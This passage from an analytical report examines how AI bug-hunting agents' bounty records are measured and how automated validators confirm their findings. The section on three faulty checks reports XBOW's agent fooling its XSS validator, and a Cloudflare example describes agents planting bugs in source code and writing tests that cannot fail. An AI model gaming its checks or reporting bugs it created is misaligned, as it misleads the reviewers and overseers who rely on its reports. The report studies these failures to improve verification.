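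Some programs knowingly accept findings that nobody could exploit. In 2026, GitHub's *Raising the bar* announced that reports without significant security impact would earn merchandise instead of a bounty, even if they led to a change in the code or documentation. Some older bounties may have gone to such findings, so a count of paid reports can include improvements as well as vulnerabilities.

### Disputes over severity

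XBOW presented the GlobalProtect flaw as one of its most impactful findings. Palo Alto Networks rated it 2.0 out of 10 (low), or 5.5 (medium) for customers who had enabled a feature that makes stealing passwords easier. Those ratings take into account whether attackers are known to be using the flaw. Without that adjustment, the scores are 5.1 and 6.9. The flaw therefore has four defensible scores, from low to just short of high, so the finder and the payer can disagree about its severity in good faith.

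### Do reviewers treat the same flaw alike?

The most direct measurement comes from Zheng and colleagues, who collected 9,942 published reports from 316 HackerOne programs. They used a language model to score how similar the texts were, and found 259 pairs of near-identical reports of the same type of flaw that had received different verdicts. The finder with the higher reputation had the better outcome in 155 pairs (60%), and the finder with the lower reputation did in 66 (25%). In the other 38, the two reputations were equal.

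The researchers suggest that reviewers are more lenient toward established finders. If so, a hackbot company with a leading account would have an advantage over a new one submitting the same work. But the evidence is only suggestive. The pairs can come from different programs with different rules, as in the clickjacking example. Reputation also rises when programs accept reports, so a better verdict can cause a higher reputation as well as result from it. Because the researchers discarded similar reports that had received the same verdict, the 259 pairs don't show how often reviewers are inconsistent.

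In a second test, they trained a model to predict verdicts from the text of the reports, then looked at the reports it predicted would be rejected. Reviewers had accepted 59% of these when the finder's reputation was above the median and 31% when it was below. Reviewers may have given known finders the benefit of the doubt. But experienced finders may also write short reports about real flaws, and a model that used only the text would underrate those reports.

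### What the incentives do to the numbers

*Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models why finders submit so many invalid reports. In the model, a finder makes D discoveries, of which a share Φ are real flaws, and has time to check I of them. The finder discards those that turn out to be false and submits the rest, including the unchecked ones. The programs then receive ΦD valid reports and (1 − Φ)(D − I) invalid ones.

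Checking doesn't affect the number of valid reports, so it takes time without earning the finder anything. If the program doesn't penalize invalid reports, the finder's best strategy in the model is not to check.

If an agent makes D discoveries, a fraction Φ of them are real, and its operator checks I of them and discards the false ones, the share of valid reports is ΦD / (D − (1 − Φ)I). Suppose an agent makes 100 discoveries and 20 are real. If the operator submits all 100 without checking, 20% are valid. If the operator checks 90 and discards the 72 false ones, 28 reports remain and 71% are valid. If the operator checks all 100, the share is 100%, although the agent has found the same 20 flaws in each case.

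Platforms can force finders to check their reports more carefully. HackerOne reported that 54% of submissions were invalid before it began to tackle the problem in 2015. It then let programs demand a minimum track record and limit how many reports each finder could submit. The invalid share fell to around 25%, though nothing suggests that finders had become twice as good at finding flaws. Laszka and colleagues warn that strict rules also reduce the number of valid reports, because some capable finders stay away.

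Their model assumes that the company judges every report correctly. In practice, a company saves the bounty each time it rejects a valid report. Oyama and colleagues stress that the company also bears the damage if an attacker exploits an unreported flaw, and the same is true of a flaw it wrongly dismissed. VDPs pay no bounties, so they lack this incentive to reject valid reports, which is another reason to list their acceptances separately.

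### What the agent missed

Even perfectly accurate verdicts would cover only what the operator submitted, so they can't measure recall, which may be low even when an agent's record looks excellent.

Laszka and colleagues cite a 2013 experiment by Edmundson and others, in which 30 people reviewed the code of a small web application containing seven known flaws. No one found all seven, although a random half of the group would together have found them all about 95% of the time. In a bounty program, a reviewer who found and reported only two of the seven would have every report judged valid, and the five missed flaws would not appear in their record.

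The operator also chooses the targets, as bug hunters have always done. Those in the survey by Akgul and colleagues rated scope as the most important factor in choosing a program. Of the 24 interviewees, 15 preferred wide scopes, usually because they expected more bugs there. One looked for unpaid programs because "it's easy to find vulnerabilities" in them.

Magpie and Heron are two invented agents. Magpie's operator runs it against hundreds of unpaid programs that few people have tested, and has staff discard most of its findings. Heron's operator runs it against five paid programs that experts have searched for years, and submits nearly every finding. In this example, all the discarded findings were false, no informative report described a real flaw, and each accepted or duplicate report concerned a separate flaw.

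| | Magpie | Heron |
|---|---|---|
| Raw findings | 1,000 | 110 |
| Discarded by staff | 900 | 10 |
| Submitted | 100 | 100 |
| Accepted | 50 | 50 |
| Duplicate | 5 | 40 |
| Informative or not applicable | 45 | 10 |
| Real flaws in the targets | 2,000 | 150 |

Both agents have an acceptance rate of 50%, but only 55 of Magpie's 1,000 raw findings (6%) were real, compared with 90 of Heron's 110 (82%). Magpie found 3% of the flaws in its targets and Heron found 60%. No actual bounty record could contain the last row of the table, and operators rarely publish the first two rows.

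Validity rates from different platforms are hard to compare. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) says that 49% of hackbot reports were valid in a five-month review. Jenkins (2026), in *Common AI misconceptions debugged!*, puts the figure for a new researcher on Intigriti at about 15%. These figures don't show that hackbots are three times as accurate as human beginners, because HackerOne required people to check the hackbots' findings before submission, the targets were different, and the two platforms may not define "valid" in the same way. XBOW also submitted so many of the hackbot reports that the 49% may mostly reflect the results of one agent.

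### Why early counts mislead

Programs reach some verdicts faster than others, which can distort an acceptance rate calculated while reports are still undecided. Suppose an agent's operator submits 20 reports at the end of each week, and programs eventually accept half. Rejections take one week and acceptances take six. When the operator submits the tenth batch, programs have rejected 90 reports, accepted 40 and left 70 undecided, so the acceptance rate is 20%. The usual remedy is to exclude undecided reports, but that raises the rate only to 31%, still well below the final 50%.

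The bias can also go the other way. GitLab tells its staff to prioritize reports by severity, so an early count there might contain a larger share of serious, valid findings than the final count. But GitLab also tells them to close duplicates, which probably take less time to process than new flaws. An outsider can't work out which effect is larger.

A better method is to take all the reports submitted in a fixed period, such as one quarter, and wait until programs have decided nearly all of them. Even then some verdicts will change, as Zendesk's did.

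### Should a duplicate count for the agent or against it?

The case for counting duplicates is that the agent found a real flaw without help. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), which examined security reports for Chromium and Firefox, treats a duplicate from a different hunter as an independent rediscovery. If two people found a flaw separately, an attacker might too. *Proposal of a Novel Bug Bounty Implementation Using Gamification* (2020) notes that, outside bug bounties, software maintainers often welcome repeat reports.

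The number of duplicates also depends on how many others are looking, as FireCompass's results suggested. Oyama and colleagues cite research showing that duplicates rose disproportionately when the Covid-19 pandemic brought more people into bug bounties.

However, three of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said duplicates mainly affect people who go after easy bugs, so a high share of duplicates may be a sign that an agent finds only what everyone finds. Outsiders also can't check whether a report labeled a duplicate is one. Some hunters wanted programs to add them to the original report, even without a reward, to assure them that it existed.

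Duplicates should count as evidence that the agent can recognize a flaw, but not as evidence of what it contributed to a program. They should never count if the agent's own operator filed the original report or if the program had rejected it.

Duplicate reports can also give a company a rough idea of an agent's recall. If other finders reported 40 flaws in Larkfield's shop in a year and an agent independently reported ten of the same ones, it found a quarter of what the others found. It probably found a smaller share of all the flaws in the shop, since flaws that several people find tend to be the easy ones. Only Larkfield could do this calculation, because it alone has all the reports.

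### What a published record must state

Nobody can compare two agents' records unless both operators state the following:

- **Programs:** which programs the agent tested, or at least how many, how the operator chose them, and which types of flaw they exclude.
- **Payment:** separate results for paid programs and VDPs.
- **Denominator:** the number of reports submitted and the number in each state, including undecided and withdrawn ones. The operator should also say what counts as one finding. At Google, as Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, explain, one report can produce several bugs, most produce none, and reviewers merge bugs with the same cause.
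- **Date:** when the operator submitted the reports and when it counted the verdicts.
- **Human filtering:** how many raw findings the agent produced, how many people discarded, and why.
- **Duplicates:** how many there were, whether the headline rate includes them, and how many repeated the agent's own reports or ones that programs had rejected.

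## Checking findings automatically before they are submitted

An operator whose agent makes a thousand raw findings, as Magpie did, can pay people to weed out the false ones, but software would be cheaper. In the August 2025 Black Hat talk, Dolan-Gavitt argued that the obvious automated check, asking a language model whether each finding is real, doesn't work, because vulnerabilities are rare.

### The base-rate problem

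The talk's example is a medical test for a disease that 1 person in 10,000 has. The test gives the right answer for 99% of people with the disease and 99% of people without it. Out of a million people, 100 have the disease, and the test finds 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the 999,900 healthy people, which is 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 positive results, about 1%, are true.

Nobody knows what share of web pages have a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw, but suppose it is 1 in 1,000. If a model with the same 99% accuracy checks 100,000 pages, it flags 99 of the 100 flawed pages and 999 of the 99,900 sound ones, so 9% of its findings are true. If 1 page in 100 had a flaw, half of its findings would be true.

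In general, let r be the share of pages with a flaw, h the share of flawed pages that the model flags, and f the share of sound pages that it flags. The share of its findings that are true is rh / (rh + (1 − r)f). When r is small, this share depends almost entirely on f. In the 1-in-1,000 case, finding all 100 flaws instead of 99 would hardly change the 9%. To reach 90%, the model would have to cut its false alarms from 999 to 11, or about one sound page in 9,000.

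Repeated attempts make a false claim more likely. If an agent has a 1% chance of making a false claim each time it attacks a sound application, and the attempts are independent, it has about a 63% chance of making at least one false claim in 100 attempts.

Agents can still make false claims even when they can run commands and test their own ideas. Dolan-Gavitt showed a case in which an agent tried to read the target's password file, but because of a quoting mistake in its command, it read the one on its own machine and mistook that for a finding.

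### Evidence that ordinary code can check

XBOW's remedy was to take the decision away from the model. The agent has to supply evidence in a set format, and a validator written in ordinary code tests it.

The strongest evidence is a canary, a planted file or record that the agent can reach only by exploiting a flaw. XBOW's canaries contain a long random identifier that nobody could realistically guess, so an agent that returns it must have reached the place where it was hidden. According to XBOW's *Validate results with canary tokens*, the software that coordinates the attack receives only the canary's location and its hash, a kind of fingerprint that can't feasibly be turned back into the original. The software can use the hash to check the agent's answer, but the agent can't copy the answer from its instructions. Canaries also let the agent prove a flaw without touching anyone's real data.

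Scanners have used coded tests for decades. A language model makes them more flexible because it can work out how to produce the required evidence on a particular site. For a suspected SQL injection, XBOW has the agent supply two requests, one that makes the database pause for one second and one that makes it pause for five. The validator sends both and measures the difference in response times. If the site accepts input only in an unusual encoding, the agent has to discover that, but the validator stays the same.

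Academic systems use the same approach. The tool in *Taint-Style Vulnerability Detection and Confirmation for Node.js Packages Using LLM Agent Reasoning* (2026) accepts a path traversal finding only if the attack reads a file prepared for the test.

### What the target's owner has to do

Dolan-Gavitt sorted validators by how much help they need from the target's owner and whether a person has to set them up:

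| Preparation | Type of flaw | What the validator looks for |
|---|---|---|
| None | XSS | A message that a script opens on the target's own page |
| None | Open redirect | A visit that starts on the target and ends at an address XBOW chose |
| None | Cache poisoning | A harmful response that the cache gives to a later, normal request |
| Software plants a canary | File access, remote code execution | A string from a file outside the site's public folders |
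| Software plants a canary | Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | A string from a server that only the target's own network can reach |
| Software plants a canary | SQL injection | A string from the target's database |
| A person plants a canary | Access control, some business logic | A string from another user's private data or an administrators' page |

Automatically planting canaries works well for open-source applications, because the tester runs a private copy and can put anything in it. An agent in a bug bounty program can't plant a file on Larkfield's server. It doesn't need to for XSS, open redirects and cache poisoning, but for file access, SQL injection and SSRF it has to rely on heuristics, which are signs that usually indicate a flaw. Dolan-Gavitt said these produce somewhat more false positives, which probably explains much of the 0% to 10% range that XBOW's founder gave for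 false positives.

Testers can sometimes plant canaries by hand on a live site. A tester could open two accounts at Larkfield's shop, enter a random string in the second customer's address, and tell an agent logged in as the first customer to find it. That would catch the invoice flaw from Mara's report. Planting a canary on an administrators' page requires someone with administrator access. XBOW used hand-planted canaries to find an authorization flaw in Redmine, an open-source project management system.

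A canary string must be planted where an agent can't read it without breaking in. XBOW tells customers to keep it out of public fields, logs, error messages and any source code they hand over. If an agent can find the string through ordinary browsing, the check may confirm a vulnerability that doesn't exist.

### Two checks, step by step

For XSS, the agent submits a web address, together with a saved browser session if the flaw appears only after login. The validator then does the following:

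1. It opens the address in a headless browser, which is a normal browser that runs without a window.
2. It waits for a dialog box with an agreed message.
3. It checks that the dialog came from the target's site and not from somewhere else.

If the right dialog appears in the right place, an outsider's code has run on the page, which is the definition of the flaw.

Cache poisoning takes more work. A cache decides whether two visitors want the same page by comparing some parts of their requests and ignoring others. If an ignored part can trigger an error, an attacker may be able to store the error page and have the cache serve it to everyone. The agent submits a normal request, names the ignored part and gives the value that causes the error. The validator then takes these steps:

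1. It sends the normal request ten times to establish what the site usually returns, and discards responses that vary.
2. It sends the request with the harmful value, which should return an error.
3. It sends the normal request again. If the error comes back, the cache has stored it.

Each test carries a random marker that gives it its own entry in the cache, so real customers don't receive the error page. The ten requests at the start are a control, because a site that happened to break down during the test could otherwise look vulnerable.

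### False alarms against missed flaws

The designer of a validator has to decide how much proof to require. Dolan-Gavitt gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker read files on a server.

A lenient validator accepts a finding if one request returns the server's list of user accounts, a standard file with a well-known format. This lets through more false findings, because a page might show such a list for another reason, such as in a tutorial. A strict validator requires a short program that takes any file name and returns that file from the server. This is much harder to satisfy by accident, but it would reject a real flaw that exposes only one folder or one type of file.

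Whether a lenient or a strict check is better depends on the consequences of each kind of error. Suppose the lenient check passes 95 real flaws and 20 false ones, while the strict check passes 60 real flaws and no false ones. On HackerOne, if programs accept every real flaw and close every false one as not applicable, the lenient check earns 95 × 7 − 20 × 5 = 565 reputation points and the strict one earns 420. An operator who wants a high ranking would therefore choose the lenient check, and the programs would have to review 20 false reports. The strict check would avoid those reviews but leave out 35 real flaws that the lenient one passes.

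### How the agent passed three faulty checks

XBOW's agent kept attacking until a validator accepted its evidence, so it could also finish the task by exploiting a gap in the validator. As Dolan-Gavitt put it, "Cheating is easier than finding 0day!" (a 0day is a previously unknown flaw). Canaries, the secret strings that some validators look for, were fairly reliable. The agent got false evidence past the XSS validator, which has no secret string to look for, in three ways.

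In the first case, the validator didn't check what kind of address the agent had submitted. Browsers accept some addresses that contain code instead of pointing to a website. The agent submitted one of these, and the browser ran the code and showed the expected dialog, although the target had no flaw. A validator therefore has to confirm that the evidence involves the target.

The second case arose because XBOW had switched off the same-origin policy in the validator's browser. Browsers normally enforce this policy to stop a page on one site from interfering with pages on another. With it off, the agent found that it could rewrite the browser's history, which presumably made a dialog from elsewhere appear to come from the target. The test browser needs the same protections as a victim's browser, because an attack that works only without them wouldn't work on a real victim.

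The third gap came from a check that XBOW loosened on purpose. Some sites have firewalls that block attempts to open a dialog, so XBOW also accepted a message written to the browser's log, where developers look for errors. This helped the agent prove real flaws on protected sites, but a log message is easier to fake than a dialog because ordinary pages can produce one. The agent then got messages into the log without an XSS flaw. One likely route is that a site's own scripts write to the log and may include text that a visitor typed.

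This behavior continued after the models of 2025. *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), by the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, describes agents that edited a program's source code so that their exploit would work, then reported the bug they had just created. Others wrote tests that could not fail, such as one showing that a function for running commands runs commands. Cloudflare now runs every exploit as a test against the original code, and a separate program checks that the files named in the report exist.

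### Checks without a control

A validator can also be wrong when the agent has done nothing to mislead it. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) reran 102 scripts from a research benchmark. Each script was supposed to reproduce a known vulnerability and report whether it had succeeded. When a script produced a sign of success, Chen tried to run it again on a version of the software with the flaw fixed. These reruns gave a verdict in 30 cases, and in 20 of them the sign of success still appeared. Chen also tested 19 cases with harmless input, and in 7 of them the script still reported the flaw.

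One script crashed OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, as expected, but it did so by calling a function in a way that crashes every version, including the repaired one. Another script reported failure even though its attack worked, because it looked for a file that the attack never created.

Overall, the scripts' own checks reported success for 60% of the real reproductions (the sensitivity) and 55% of the others (a specificity of 45%), so a positive result was almost no evidence of a real reproduction. Chen's cases came from a single collection of research prototypes and give little indication of how often commercial validators fail.

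Coded checks can produce far fewer false alarms. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of whether people can lead coding agents into writing vulnerable software, runs a real attack against a fresh copy of each program. When 100 of the positive results were repeated by hand, 20 from each of five types of flaw, all were confirmed. With no errors in 100 cases, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%, which is far below the rate Chen measured.

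Flaws found in a live bounty program are new, so there is no repaired version to compare against. A harmless request can serve as the control instead. XBOW's cache validator uses its ten normal requests this way, and the SQL injection validator similarly compares a short delay with a long one. A real injection makes the two response times differ by about four seconds, while a slow site would delay both requests.

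### The Docker Hub study

XBOW's trial on applications from Docker Hub shows what validators make possible. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues chose the applications by looking at each repository's downloads, stars, size and date of last update. They also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet whether the contents looked like a mature web application for which the planned attacks made sense.

The agent made up to 400 attempts on each application, 100 for each of four groups of flaws: file access and remote code execution, XSS, SSRF, and, if the application had a database, SQL injection. If 1% of attempts on applications without flaws had ended in a false claim, people would have had to read up to about 4,000 false reports for every thousand such applications. With a reliable validator, extra attempts use only computing time.

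By the time of Dolan-Gavitt's talk, XBOW had reported 174 vulnerabilities. These had received 22 CVE identifiers, the catalog numbers for publicly known vulnerabilities, and 154 more were pending. Most of the evidence that the flaws were real therefore still came from XBOW's own validators. The talk's abstract gives a higher total, "over 200 zero days", which may include some of the backlog of about 650 issues.

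The study also found ways for an agent to retrieve a canary without finding a flaw in the software. Many applications come with a default administrator password, and until XBOW changed these passwords, the agent produced many "solves" by logging in with them. It was also good at exploiting internal services that the test setup had left open to the network. In both cases the agent reached the secret because of a mistake in the test setup. Retrieving a canary therefore shows that the agent gained access, but someone still has to check whether a flaw in the software allowed it.

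Validators don't speed up reporting, which XBOW had found the hardest part to automate. XBOW had heard nothing after 90 days from the maintainers of MapProxy, a program for serving maps, about a flaw in it. A year later, *Antiproof* (Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit. Its system has to demonstrate that an attacker would gain a specific ability, such as reading files or bypassing a login, and a coded check confirms each demonstration. The system produced 510 such proofs across 50 widely used systems, but the researchers had time to select only 100 findings for manual review and disclosure.

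### Checking by a second model

In a 2025 talk, Dolan-Gavitt concluded that language models "cannot (yet) be trusted" to validate their own findings. Dolan-Gavitt acknowledged that this might change, since models from Google and OpenAI had just reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by checking their own work.

The base-rate problem is less severe for the second model than for the first, because the second judges findings, and flaws are much more common among findings than among the pages the first model judges. Suppose 20 of an agent's 100 findings are real. A checker that passes every real finding and 6% of the false ones would let through 20 real findings and about 5 false ones, so 80% of the remaining findings would be real. If the same checker were applied to pages, and one page in 1,000 had a flaw, less than 2% of the pages it flagged would have one.

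This calculation assumes that the second model doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes, but it may accept the same wrong argument. Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, set up a bot to disprove another bot's findings, and it cut the share of false findings only from about 80% to 60%.

A second model is good at checking findings when the evidence is missing or plainly doesn't fit the claim. *AI Pentesting Without the Noise* (Conde, 2025) describes a checking agent at the security company Ethiack that reads the full log of an attack. In one case, the attacking agent reported an XSS flaw after seeing suspicious text in a job description on a server. The checker found that the agent had only read existing text and had never shown that any code ran. In another, the agent inferred an SSRF flaw from varying response times, and the checker rejected the report because nothing showed access to an internal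 system. Ethiack chose these examples itself, and it calls the method "not foolproof".

A checker can remove false alarms, but it can also discard real flaws. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) had models from 2025 check alerts from code scanners, which search source code for suspicious patterns. On a benchmark of small test programs, the scanners together had flagged 98.3% of those without flaws. The best combination of model and agent software reduced this to 6.3%.

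Alerts from real Java projects were harder. One agent running OpenAI's GPT-5 recognized 28 of 30 false alarms but also dismissed 12 of 18 real flaws. The same agent software with a DeepSeek model kept all 19 real flaws but removed only 12 of 31 false alarms. An operator who knew only the share of submitted reports that were valid would prefer the GPT-5 version, even though it dismissed two thirds of the real flaws. The trade-off was less severe in a later test on C and C++ code, where the best combination from the benchmark recognized 21 of 22 false alarms and lost only one of 28 real flaws.

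At Cloudflare, a program first checks that the files and paths in a finding exist, and an isolated agent then tries to disprove the finding. This agent can't file findings of its own, so it has no incentive to agree with the ones it reviews. Of 20,799 candidates, about 12,057 (58%) passed both checks. A different model then reassesses these findings using information about how Cloudflare runs the software. This second stage also took in findings from another source. After it removed duplicates and low-risk or misdirected reports, 7,245 findings remained for engineers to fix.

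These figures show how much the filters removed, but not how often the filters were right, because no outsider judged a sample of the findings that passed or failed. Cloudflare refuses to estimate how many flaws it misses, and says repeated runs keep finding new ones.

The best evidence from outside reviewers concerns Anthropic's Claude models. By November 2, 2026, according to Anthropic (2026), outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities that the models had found in open-source software. The firms confirmed 6,009 of those they reviewed, or 94.2%. That count includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, so the rate should be compared with the broadest one calculated for XBOW. The 94.2% rate is far higher than Dolan-Gavitt's argument would lead one to expect from a model that merely gives its opinion.

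But the candidates probably weren't based on opinion alone. Most of the flaws that Anthropic has published are memory errors, where a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for it, and standard tools can detect these automatically when they happen. The firms had also reviewed only 17% of the candidates, prioritizing serious ones. Schneier raised a related objection in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* to earlier figures for Claude Mythos Preview, one of the models involved. He argued that nobody can tell whether the published successes are representative without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output. The 94.2% figure provides that information for the candidates that reached reviewers, but it excludes anything the models had considered and dropped before then.

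XBOW now relies on AI agents to confirm most types of flaw. Its *Vulnerability classification* lists 54 types of exploitable weakness. Ordinary code confirms 15 of them, including XSS, SQL injection, SSRF and open redirects. AI agents confirm the other 39, and XBOW warns that "some false positives are possible" for these. On its product page in December 2026, XBOW said that code confirms the findings in every type of flaw past the preview stage, but its own table lists 35 such types that AI agents confirm. Customers can look up a finding's type in the table to judge how far to trust it.

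### Where evidence isn't enough

XBOW says it has no false positives for the 15 vulnerability types that code confirms. This can only mean that the software behaved as the agent said it did. Proof that a file is readable doesn't show whether it should be readable, as with Dolan-Gavitt's home storage devices.

Cloudflare deals with part of this by requiring each agent to identify the attacker and the boundary the attack crosses before it files a finding. This rules out, for example, a report that someone with permission to change a database can change it. The model can still misjudge where the boundary lies.

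With insecure direct object references (IDORs), the server's response almost never shows whether the user should have had access. A vulnerable server returns a normal page when a customer requests another customer's invoice, but a shared calendar that is working correctly might respond the same way. Muñoz (2026), in *Getting to "Should I?", Instead of "Can I?"*, describes how XBOW, where Muñoz works, tried to solve this. In the first version, a model listed the arguments for and against a suspected IDOR and then decided whether it was real. This worked better than expected, but the model was guessing how the application was supposed to behave.

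XBOW then added agents that log in as an administrator, a manager or an ordinary user, browse without attacking anything, and record what each role can do. The checking model compares a suspected flaw with these records. Muñoz says that false positives fell significantly but gives no figures. The method has a gap, because normal browsing can include things the owner doesn't want users to be able to do. If Larkfield's shop listed other customers' invoices on everyone's account page, the browsing agents might record that as normal.

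A canary avoids the guessing, but only because a person has already decided that a certain field should be private. It also works only for flaws that reveal something. If a customer can redeem one voucher twice, no secret is exposed, so a canary would not detect the flaw. A coded check could confirm that the shop gave the discount both times, but someone would first have to specify that each voucher is good for one use.

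## What the mix of vulnerability types shows about verifiability

Verifiability is how easily and reliably someone can check a finding without trusting the finder. A browser can confirm a cross-site scripting (XSS) flaw in seconds, but confirming a flaw in a shop's voucher system requires knowing the shop's rules. If agents do best where findings are easy to check, XSS and similar types should make up most of their accepted reports, as they did in HackerOne's figures for 2025.

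### One year of hackbot reports

HackerOne's 2025 report covers the twelve months to June 30, 2025. Williams's *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security* says that hackbots submitted more than 1,100 reports in that period and that 78% of the valid ones were XSS. The validity rate was 49%, and HackerOne put the number of valid reports at more than 560, so about 440 were XSS and about 120 were other types.

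XSS is also the most common type among all valid reports on the platform, but its share there is only 16%. HackerOne counted about 84,900 valid reports in the same twelve months, including these:

| Type | Valid reports | Share of all | Change in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| XSS | 13,197 | 16% | −14% |
| Improper access control | 8,787 | 10% | +18% |
| Information disclosure | 8,013 | 9% | −2% |
| Misconfiguration | 6,105 | 7% | +29% |
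| Insecure direct object reference (IDOR) | 6,016 | 7% | +29% |
| Business logic errors | 2,001 | 2% | +19% |
| SQL injection | 1,213 | 1% | −23% |
| Server-side request forgery (SSRF) | 822 | 1% | About 0% |

HackerOne says that researchers and triagers now file some flaws they used to call "improper authorization" under "improper access control" or IDOR. The "improper authorization" category has another 1,168 reports. Relabeling can't explain much of the growth, though, because the three categories together rose by about 19%.

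Hackbots supplied roughly 3% of HackerOne's valid XSS reports and 0.2% of its other valid reports. One company, XBOW, accounts for more than nine tenths of the hackbot total, having filed nearly 1,060 reports by June 24, 2025. HackerOne's report refers to a "5-month review", so its hackbot figures may start only in February 2025, when the platform formally admitted hackbots. That would make little difference, since XBOW had filed just 65 of its reports by about then.

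The 78% therefore applies to the agent XBOW had in the first half of 2025, on the targets XBOW picked for it. Williams presents the figure as a sign of where hackbots in general are strongest, but one company's results can't support a claim that broad.

### Why cheap checks might produce this mix

Casey Ellis, the founder of the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, told CyberScoop that the flaws XBOW and similar agents find vary widely in impact but are all "relatively easy to test for, and easy to programmatically confirm". Language models work well with firm instructions and clear feedback, and the search for these flaws provides both. For example, an agent looking for XSS can submit some text, see which characters the site removed, and adjust its next attempt. It gets no such feedback when looking for a way to abuse a refund process, because the shop's software handles an abusive refund exactly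 like an honest one.

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. A sudoku takes a while to solve, but anyone can check the solution at a glance. Other tasks are harder to check than to do, such as a new diet, which takes a minute to propose and years to test. A task is easy to verify in this sense when people agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the check tracks quality closely and can rank solutions instead of just passing or failing them.

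XSS has all of these properties except the last, since a script either runs or doesn't. Wei notes that most AI benchmarks also lack the last one. A refund flaw lacks the first property, because the shop's own staff might disagree about whether it is a flaw.

Ellis is describing an agent at work and Wei is describing a model in training, so both could be right. But we can't predict from either argument how many flaws of each type an agent will report, because even a model that had mastered SQL injection would report very few cases if its targets contained very few.

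### Other explanations for the same figures

The number of accepted reports of one type is roughly F × R × D × A:

- F is the number of such flaws in the targets.
- R is the share of them that the agent gets a chance to test.
- D is the share of those that it detects and can prove.
- A is the share of the resulting reports that programs accept.

Ellis's explanation is about D, but any of the four can produce a lopsided mix. Suppose a group of sites has 300 XSS flaws and 300 access-control flaws, and an agent proves one in ten of the flaws it can reach, regardless of type. If 80% of the XSS flaws but 10% of the access-control flaws are on pages that don't require a login, an agent without an account will find 24 XSS flaws and 3 access-control flaws. XSS makes up 89% of its findings, even though the agent proves the same share of the reachable flaws of each type.

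XSS is the most commonly reported flaw on HackerOne, at 16%, and its share is even larger in some other programs. Wordfence (2025), a security company that pays for flaws in WordPress software, counted 117 in-scope reports in August 2025, of which 41 (35%) were XSS, 20 were SQL injection and 15 were missing authorization. Both XSS shares are far below XBOW's 78%, but they cover only what people chose to report, and people may not bother to report minor XSS flaws on sites that pay nothing. XBOW sent many of its reports to such sites, where the number of unreported XSS flaws could be much larger than the platform's totals suggest.

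XBOW's founder didn't say how often the agent had login details, and it may often have had none. XSS flaws are often on public search pages and forms, but most IDORs are in areas that only a logged-in user can reach.

XBOW looked for vulnerabilities it could check, and on live sites it had full checks for only three types: XSS, open redirects and cache poisoning. This partly matches Ellis's explanation, except that the limit comes from the builders' tools rather than the model's abilities.

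Many programs exclude harmless open redirects, and some exclude cache poisoning. That left XSS as the only one of the three types that XBOW could both confirm reliably and expect most programs to accept.

These explanations don't exclude each other, and the HackerOne figures alone can't separate them. XBOW's trial on Docker Hub applications removes some of them.

### What the Docker Hub trial rules out

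For each of the trial's four groups of flaws, the agent had 100 attempts per application, and its findings had to pass a validator. No bounty program's rules applied. Dolan-Gavitt gave the percentage of each type among the 174 reported flaws. The table below converts these percentages to counts and sorts the flaws by the group of attempts they most likely came from.

| Group | Flaws reported | Total | Share |
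|---|---|---|---|
| XSS | 80 reflected, 10 stored | 90 | 52% |
| File access and remote code execution | 18 path traversal, 11 remote code execution, 6 other file reads, 2 template injection | 37 | 21% |
| SSRF | 14 | 14 | 8% |
| SQL injection | 1 | 1 | 0.6% |
| Outside the four groups or unclear | 16 open redirects, 12 XML external entities, 4 unlabeled | 32 | 18% |

In reflected XSS, which made up 46% of the total, the attacker's code is in a link the victim opens. In stored XSS, the site saves the code and sends it to later visitors. In template injection, the software that assembles a page runs a visitor's text as instructions.

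With equal numbers of attempts, XSS still produced more than twice as many reported flaws as file access and remote code execution, and over six times as many as SSRF. The checks for those other groups relied on canaries and were, if anything, better, since the XSS validator was the one the agent fooled three times. So a good check was not enough to make a type of flaw common in the results.

The SQL injection row is the least certain, because XBOW tried it only on applications that used a database, and Dolan-Gavitt didn't say how many did. But even if only one in ten did, the same success rate across all the applications would have produced about ten flaws, still far short of 90. More likely, SQL injection was rare in these applications.

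The 174 reported flaws are only about a fifth of what XBOW had found, since about 650 more had not yet been reported. If staff reported the simplest cases first, XSS might make up a smaller share of the full set.

Agents can also miss an easily checked flaw because they don't reach the right file. PentesterLab (2026), a company that teaches web security, describes an experiment by Eddie Zhang with a known but then-unpublished flaw in phpIPAM, a tool for managing network addresses. The flaw let a logged-in user make the server load a file it shouldn't, which a coded check can confirm. An autonomous agent missed it after almost 12 hours, and leading commercial models found it only some of the time. A model running on Zhang's own hardware found it every time, because a simple program made it read the code file by file. Nearly every model recognized the flaw once it reached the right file, so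 the results here depended on R, the chance to look at it.

The trial does offer some support for Ellis's explanation when compared with the HackerOne results. XSS made up 52% of the Docker Hub flaws and 78% of the valid hackbot reports. Leaving out open redirects, which many programs would reject, raises the Docker Hub figure to 57%. For the share to rise from 57% to 78%, the remaining types would have to fall by almost two thirds relative to XSS. Ellis's explanation would predict a fall in these types, because on HackerOne's live sites XBOW lost its canaries for file access, SSRF and SQL injection but kept its full check for XSS. However, the agent also lost access to source code, and nobody has measured the two effects separately.

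The trial says nothing about access control, which was not one of the four groups.

### A different mix outside bug bounties

XSS does not dominate where builders point agents at other targets. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Markovic, 2026) reports on Google's analysis of publicly cataloged vulnerabilities from January 2025 to August 2026. Half of the vulnerabilities that Google thought AI had probably discovered led to remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of the probable AI discoveries as low risk, compared with 69% of the others.

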